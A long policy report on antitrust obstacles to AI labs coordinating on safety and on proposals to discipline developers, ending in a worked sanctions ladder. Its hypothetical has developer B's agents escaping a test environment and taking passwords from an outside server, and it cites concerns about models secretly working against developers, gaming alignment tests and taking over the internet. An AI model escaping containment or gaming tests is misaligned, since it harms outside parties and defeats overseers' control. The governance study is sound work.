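In an essay on September 12, 2026, Amodei asked developers to coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, publicly expressed support the same day. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, now owned by SpaceX). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

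The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They allege that the coordination began to take shape by July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

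The complaint relies on the same principle as the engineers' case, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). If the plaintiffs can prove that the companies agreed to slow down, their safety motive may be a weak defense.

Proving the agreement is harder. Four industry leaders who endorse an idea on the same day may have made a deal or may simply agree in public, and courts don't infer a conspiracy from similar behaviour alone. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses over the summer after security incidents of their own. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes a loss harder to show, although progress might have been faster still without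 an agreement.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both (Koenig, October 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, November 16, 2026), but didn't decide in that ruling whether the companies broke the law.

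An agreement to disclose incidents carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow development. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that policy as a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not for discussing capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. B could therefore tell its rivals how its agents escaped and how to block the same route, but it should leave out what the model can do for customers and when it will go on sale.

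### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported Altman's reply that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Both could be right, because talks about incidents and testing are probably already legal, while a joint limit on training compute probably needs the government's help. Congress had considered the question before the essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence legislation at an earlier stage of negotiations.

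FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", suggesting that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His suspicion seems more reasonable if the companies wanted more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on October 7 that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

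Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more accommodating and invited any frontier lab with a concern to discuss it. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Developers can also ask the department for a business-review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The four firms could submit their whole incident agreement, including the sanctions. A favourable letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, though Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive.

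Republican Senator Josh Hawley rejected an exemption outright and said the companies should not be "colluding any further". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he wants companies held liable for recklessly designing agents that cause harm. Under his plan, prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. The government could then act against B without its rivals' help, but the plan targets reckless design and poor safeguards, not a failure to warn other developers.

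The harshest criticism came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, who accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A slowdown could help the leading labs as he fears, because they would keep their customers while facing less pressure to improve.

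The labs' public statements contain two answers to this charge. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least permit the talks, so they wouldn't be secret, and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which suggests he thought such talks complied with ordinary competition law.

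Neither answer gives Cohere a say in the rules. Cohere has a commercial interest in keeping the leading developers from writing them, but its later conduct is consistent with its objection, since it signed the Paris Call, which governments helped write. Developers could meet part of the objection by letting smaller companies join on fair terms and help write the standards, as both the American statute on standards bodies and the European guidelines encourage.

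In November, by contrast, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They rely on California's unfair business practices law and, like the *Buist* plaintiffs, reject the idea that the industry may regulate itself. If a court or legislature ordered all the developers to slow down, they could do so without agreeing among themselves, and Section 1 would be much less of an obstacle.

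## Proposed bodies and agreements for disciplining AI developers

Courts and legislatures may take years to require anything, so several people have proposed arrangements that could start sooner. Most of the proposals cover who would monitor developers in more detail than what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed one of the earliest plans. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. If a model had one, its developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then analyse the capability, add safeguards and resume only after reaching an agreed level of safety.

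Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

| Version | Who tests the models | Why a firm would pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer | Public pressure |
| Agreement | Each developer | It promised the other developers |
| Shared auditor | One auditor for all members | It promised to pause if any member's model failed |
| Legal duty | Each developer, because the law requires it | The law requires that too |

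In a coordinated pause, developers that did nothing wrong stop along with the one whose model failed, so the pause isn't a punishment. A developer has less reason to hide a bad result because its rivals can't overtake it while it fixes the model. But a false alarm also stops every developer. If each of four developers has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one mistaken pause is about 18.5%.

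The version with a shared auditor would suit developers A, B, C and D best. One auditor could apply the same standard to all four and see their results without passing secrets between them. But if B refused to pause, the others would have only the remedies they had written into the contract. Alaga and Schuett also expected antitrust law to be a serious obstacle.

### A standards body or a federal agency

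Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have.

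Hassabis proposed his standards body in July. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Outside testers would monitor developers, and the regulator would decide whether they complied. Refusing a certificate would be a strong sanction if developers needed one to sell a model. Otherwise, it would matter only to customers who cared about certificates.

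Amodei had called for a federal agency in June. An agency would have the authority over developers that they lack over one another, so one developer could report another and leave the response to officials. However, Congress would first have to create the agency, which might take a long time. Amodei himself describes political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed that the federal government hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. This would stop a developer from complying with the law by writing a weak framework and following it. ARI also reported that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on criteria it hadn't specified. If so, the government was already imposing a harsher sanction than most of these plans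 include, but developers couldn't know in advance what would trigger it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September 12 essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay, The Straits Times reported.

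Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. According to Stan, the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

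A news aggregator reported in October that the authority had launched. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on people familiar with the plan, had put the launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, the authority is therefore best described as a plan.

The authority could help A and B a great deal by defining a "serious" incident and certifying an expert to examine B's logs. But Stan noted that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Adopting FINRA's rulebook wouldn't give it FINRA's power, because federal law requires brokers to join FINRA and no law would require developers to join the authority.

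The authority's most useful early power may be over auditors. An auditor that lost its certification for missing an obvious breach could lose several clients at once. However, the signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by December 31, which may be before the authority exists to certify any. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

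### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, contains a three-step plan for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
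3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wrote that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

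Bank supervisors work for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas an embedded evaluator can only observe, advise and publish. Its power therefore depends mostly on how much it may publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic has since agreed to fairly generous terms with METR, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted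 material.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, including by holding no equity in the company, but Anthropic still chooses them.

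METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was an early test of these rights. It includes a table of which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR was also free to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. Readers therefore knew that most of the best evidence was missing, which is more than they learn from a company's own redacted report.

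On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an engineer told an evaluator about B's escape under similar terms, the evaluator might have to find the logs before warning anyone. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

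Evaluators also need something definite to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that talk of verifying and auditing may be premature, because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test. Cotra's objection applies less to simple promises. For example, an evaluator can establish whether B's agents reached an outside server, even if nobody can measure how dangerous those agents were.

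By November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported these principles but asked who would judge whether a risk assessment was good enough. He doubted that a law could describe the assessment precisely enough to stop an unwilling developer from gaming it. He pointed out that Anthropic itself wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy.

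### Licensed verifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers. To encourage developers to join voluntarily, the scheme would protect certified developers from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The proposed FRONTIER Act also relies on outside bodies of this kind, known as independent verification organisations.

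Under Ball's plan, the sanction is losing the certificate and the legal protection that comes with it. If B expected such lawsuits to cost $50 million a year, the certificate would be worth that much to it annually, far more than a single fine under California law. B might still look for a lenient verifier, so the government would have to supervise the verifiers and revoke the licences of careless ones.

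Amodei disagrees with the bargain at the centre of this plan because he thinks complying with safety legislation should not protect a company from liability. Ball's reward is strong because it shields developers from claims by people injured through misuse, and those people would bear the loss if the verifier made a mistake. A verifier could offer cheaper insurance instead, but that would probably attract fewer developers.

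By late November, neither verifiers nor federal agencies had statutory backing. Tam's *United States* lists bipartisan proposals in Congress for independent audits, incident reporting, testing before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law.

### Insurance and shared liability

Developers could also jointly own an insurance company, as American nuclear operators do. The insurer would inspect each member and charge careless ones more. If B normally pays $40 million a year in premiums and a bad inspection adds 25%, B would pay an extra $10 million a year, as much as it gained by hiding the escape, until it improved. The insurer can raise premiums gradually and lower them again without a trial.

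The insurer would struggle to set fair premiums, because AI has produced few large claims to learn from. It would have to rely on inspectors' judgement, and B could call a higher premium an excuse to weaken a competitor. The insurer could also go bankrupt if one flaw in widely used software caused accidents at several developers at the same time.

Shared residual liability would give rivals a more direct reason to watch one another. If an accident caused more damage than the responsible firm could pay for, the other firms would have to cover some or all of the rest. The Price-Anderson Act imposes a limited version of this on the American nuclear industry. When damage exceeds one operator's insurance, every operator contributes, up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors.

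Suppose B causes $10 billion in damage and can pay only $4 billion. A, C and D would owe the remaining $6 billion, or $2 billion each. If B's poor containment adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of such an accident, it costs A an average of $20 million a year. A would therefore gain by spending $3 million to confront B, even if C and D did nothing. In the earlier example, better conduct by B was worth only $2 million to each of the other developers, so each waited for another to act.

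This scheme wouldn't make B more careless, because B would lose $4 billion either way. Without the scheme, the victims would bear the rest of the loss. But after an accident, A, C and D might help B play down the damage to reduce their own bills. A small developer might also be unable to pay $2 billion, so each developer's share would have to depend on its size. And A would need a right to inspect B, or it would be paying for risks it couldn't see.

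| Proposal | Who monitors | Who decides | Sanction | What its force depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Developers or a shared auditor | Developers, the auditor or the law | Public pressure, contract or law | Firms reporting bad test results |
| Hassabis's standards body | Independent testers | The body | No certificate, or restricted access | Whether developers need a certificate |
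| Amodei's federal agency | Independent testers | The agency | Restricted access | An act of Congress |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably certified auditors | Unstated | Unstated | Who joins, and what they lose by leaving |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | The company | Publicity | Access and the right to publish |
| Licensed verifiers | The verifier | The verifier, under government supervision | Loss of legal protection | Strict licensing |
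| Joint insurer | Its inspectors | The insurer | Higher premiums | Good estimates of risk |
| Shared liability | Rival developers | Courts | A share of the damages | A law or contract, and a right to inspect |

### A composite ladder of sanctions

None of these proposals, as far as their outlines show, covers every stage of a dispute, from the first question to the last sanction. The escalation ladder below combines parts of them with practices from other industries. No developers have adopted it, and its time limits are suggestions.

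The ladder needs a small office, which all members fund in advance. The office keeps a list of technical experts and draws one by lot for each case, so neither A nor B can choose the expert. A panel of three people with no ties to any member makes the rulings, and a different panel hears appeals. Members never vote on a case, because that would make B's competitors its judges and increase the antitrust risk.

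| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Time limit | Appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | A specific sign of a missed duty | Any member or evaluator | A stated reason for suspicion | 3 days to answer | None, since nothing is at stake yet | A satisfactory answer closes the case |
| 2. Independent fact-finding | No answer, or a disputed one | The office, which draws an expert | Reasonable suspicion | 10 days | The panel rules on excessive requests within 2 days | The expert finds no missed duty |
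| 3. Private finding with a deadline | The expert's report | The panel | More likely than not | 10 days to rule, then up to 30 to repair | A new panel, within 10 days | The expert confirms the repair |
| 4. Notice to the firm's board and all members | A missed repair deadline, a second breach within a year, or concealment | The panel | More likely than not, or clear and convincing for concealment | 14 days for the board to act | A new panel, within 5 days | The board adopts a repair plan |
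| 5. Publication | The board fails to act, or the firm concealed a breach | The panel | Clear and convincing | 7 days' warning | A new panel, before publication | The office publishes news of the repair |
| 6. Loss of membership benefits | The breach continues 30 days after publication | The panel | Clear and convincing | 90 days | A new panel, within 10 days | Benefits return when the firm complies |
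| 7. Expulsion | The breach continues for those 90 days, or the firm shuts out the expert | The panel | Clear and convincing | 15 days' notice, with a hearing at least 5 days before it takes effect | A new panel, then a court | The firm may reapply after 6 months and a clean inspection |
| 8. Referral to an authority | A likely crime, or a danger the members can't stop | The expert or the panel | Reasonable grounds | Immediately, at any point | The authority's own procedure | The authority closes its case |

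"Clear and convincing" is a legal standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The standard rises because a mistake does more harm higher up. If acting against an innocent firm does harm F and failing to act against a guilty one does harm M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is at least

F ÷ (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly calling B a liar in public does three times as much harm as leaving a real breach unpublished, the threshold is 75%.

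Several steps come from the case histories. When A sends B a query, C and D receive only the date, B's name and the deadline for an answer, much as in the early notices that Project Zero publishes. The notice to the board follows INPO's approach at Peach Bottom, except that INPO took years and the panel has a deadline.

At the sixth step, B would lose its vote on new standards, the right to advertise its membership and any refund of its yearly fee. It would keep receiving safety warnings. Even after expelling B, the other members should send it any warning that could prevent serious harm.

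Referral is the last step on the list, but it can happen earlier. If the escape also met a legal definition of a reportable incident, B would have to report it to the state or the European AI Office on time, regardless of the panel's progress. A may also contact an authority on its own at any time.

Without appeals, an ordinary case would take about seven months from query to expulsion. A developer could easily replace the disputed model in that time. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. The ladder therefore needs a faster procedure for stopping a danger, and concealment has to lead straight to the fourth and fifth steps.

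### A fast track for imminent danger

The office would keep an expert on call day and night. Any member, evaluator or employee could report an activity that might cause serious harm before the panel could rule. The expert would call B and decide within two hours whether to order a pause. Under the agreement, B would have to stop the named activity at once and could contest the order afterwards.

The standard of proof can be low here. If a short pause costs B $5 million and the accident it might prevent would cost $1 billion, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.5%. The expert would need only reasonable grounds to believe the danger was real, which is much less than the panel would need to accuse B of anything.

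An order would cover only one test or group of similar tests, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the panel extended it for up to 14 days. B could appeal within a day but would have to stay paused until the new panel ruled. B could resume as soon as the expert confirmed that it had contained the danger. The pause would not count as a finding of breach.

Rivals might abuse this procedure to delay B's next model. If the alarm proved false, the common fund could pay B's costs, up to a limit. The panel could charge a member that repeatedly raised alarms without evidence, but employees who raised an alarm in good faith should pay nothing.

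If B's managers refused to pause, the expert would notify B's board and the authorities the same day. The expert still couldn't switch off B's computers. An agreement could give the evaluators embedded at B a technical way to do that for specified tests, but B would have to trust them with it in advance.

### Developer B as an honest dissenter

Suppose developer B's agents escape on day 0. B misses its day 3 deadline for telling the other members, and developer A hears about the escape from an evaluator on day 6. The case can start only if the evaluator's contract allows it to tell other members.

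A sends B a query and calls the expert on duty. The expert has reasonable grounds to think that the route out of the test environment is still open, so B pauses similar tests. C and D learn only that B has received a query and when its answer is due. On day 8, B replies that the agents did no damage and that it was not required to notify anyone. B has closed the route by then, and the expert lets the tests resume.

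A disputes B's reading of "serious", so on day 9 the office draws another expert to establish the facts. The expert reads the logs on B's premises and can't take copies away. The logs match B's account. The expert also finds a memo from day 1 in which B's head of safety concluded that the agreement covered only damaging escapes. It is good evidence of an honest disagreement, because B wrote it before anyone complained.

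On day 29 the panel rules that "serious" includes any unauthorised access to an outside system, harmful or not. B should have sent a notice, but its reading of the term was reasonable, so the panel imposes no penalty and gives B five days to send the notice. In it, B explains how the agents got out but leaves out what the model can do for customers. The panel sends its interpretation to all four firms without the details of B's system.

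C then searches its records and finds two similar escapes that it hadn't considered serious. It reports both without penalty because they happened before the ruling. Amodei similarly urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face hack had happened to them. The case ends at the third step, after about a month, with all four developers following a clearer rule.

### Developer B as a concealer

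Now suppose that B's managers knew the escape was serious and hid it to protect a product launch. B gives A the same answer on day 8, and the case looks the same until the expert arrives.

On day 12 the expert notices that two hours of logs are missing. An engineer says that a manager ordered the deletion on day 2 and told the team to keep quiet until the launch. The expert looks for other evidence and finds a backup copy of the logs, which confirms that the agents took passwords from the outside server. The expert immediately refers the matter to the state attorney general, since breaking into the server may have been a crime.

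On day 29 the panel finds clear and convincing evidence of concealment. It skips the repair period and sends the finding to B's board and the other members. B also forfeits a $20 million deposit, the smallest that would deter concealment in the earlier example. A judge might consider that sum a penalty and reduce it.

The office publishes the finding on day 36, without technical details that would help other agents escape. The board has until day 43 to act. It might remove the manager, inform the server's owner and let an evaluator watch B's riskiest tests for a year. B would then keep its membership, and the office would announce the repairs.

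If the board supported the managers instead, B would lose its membership benefits on day 66 and could face expulsion on about day 171. If expelled, B might lose customers, insurance or a government contract, but it could still run its tests. By then the members would have used all their own sanctions, and only an authority could stop B.

If B had been more careful, it might have written a false memo on day 1 and deleted the backup too. The panel would then probably have treated B as an honest dissenter and ruled on the meaning of "serious" without punishing it. B would have profited from hiding the escape, but it couldn't have used the same excuse again.
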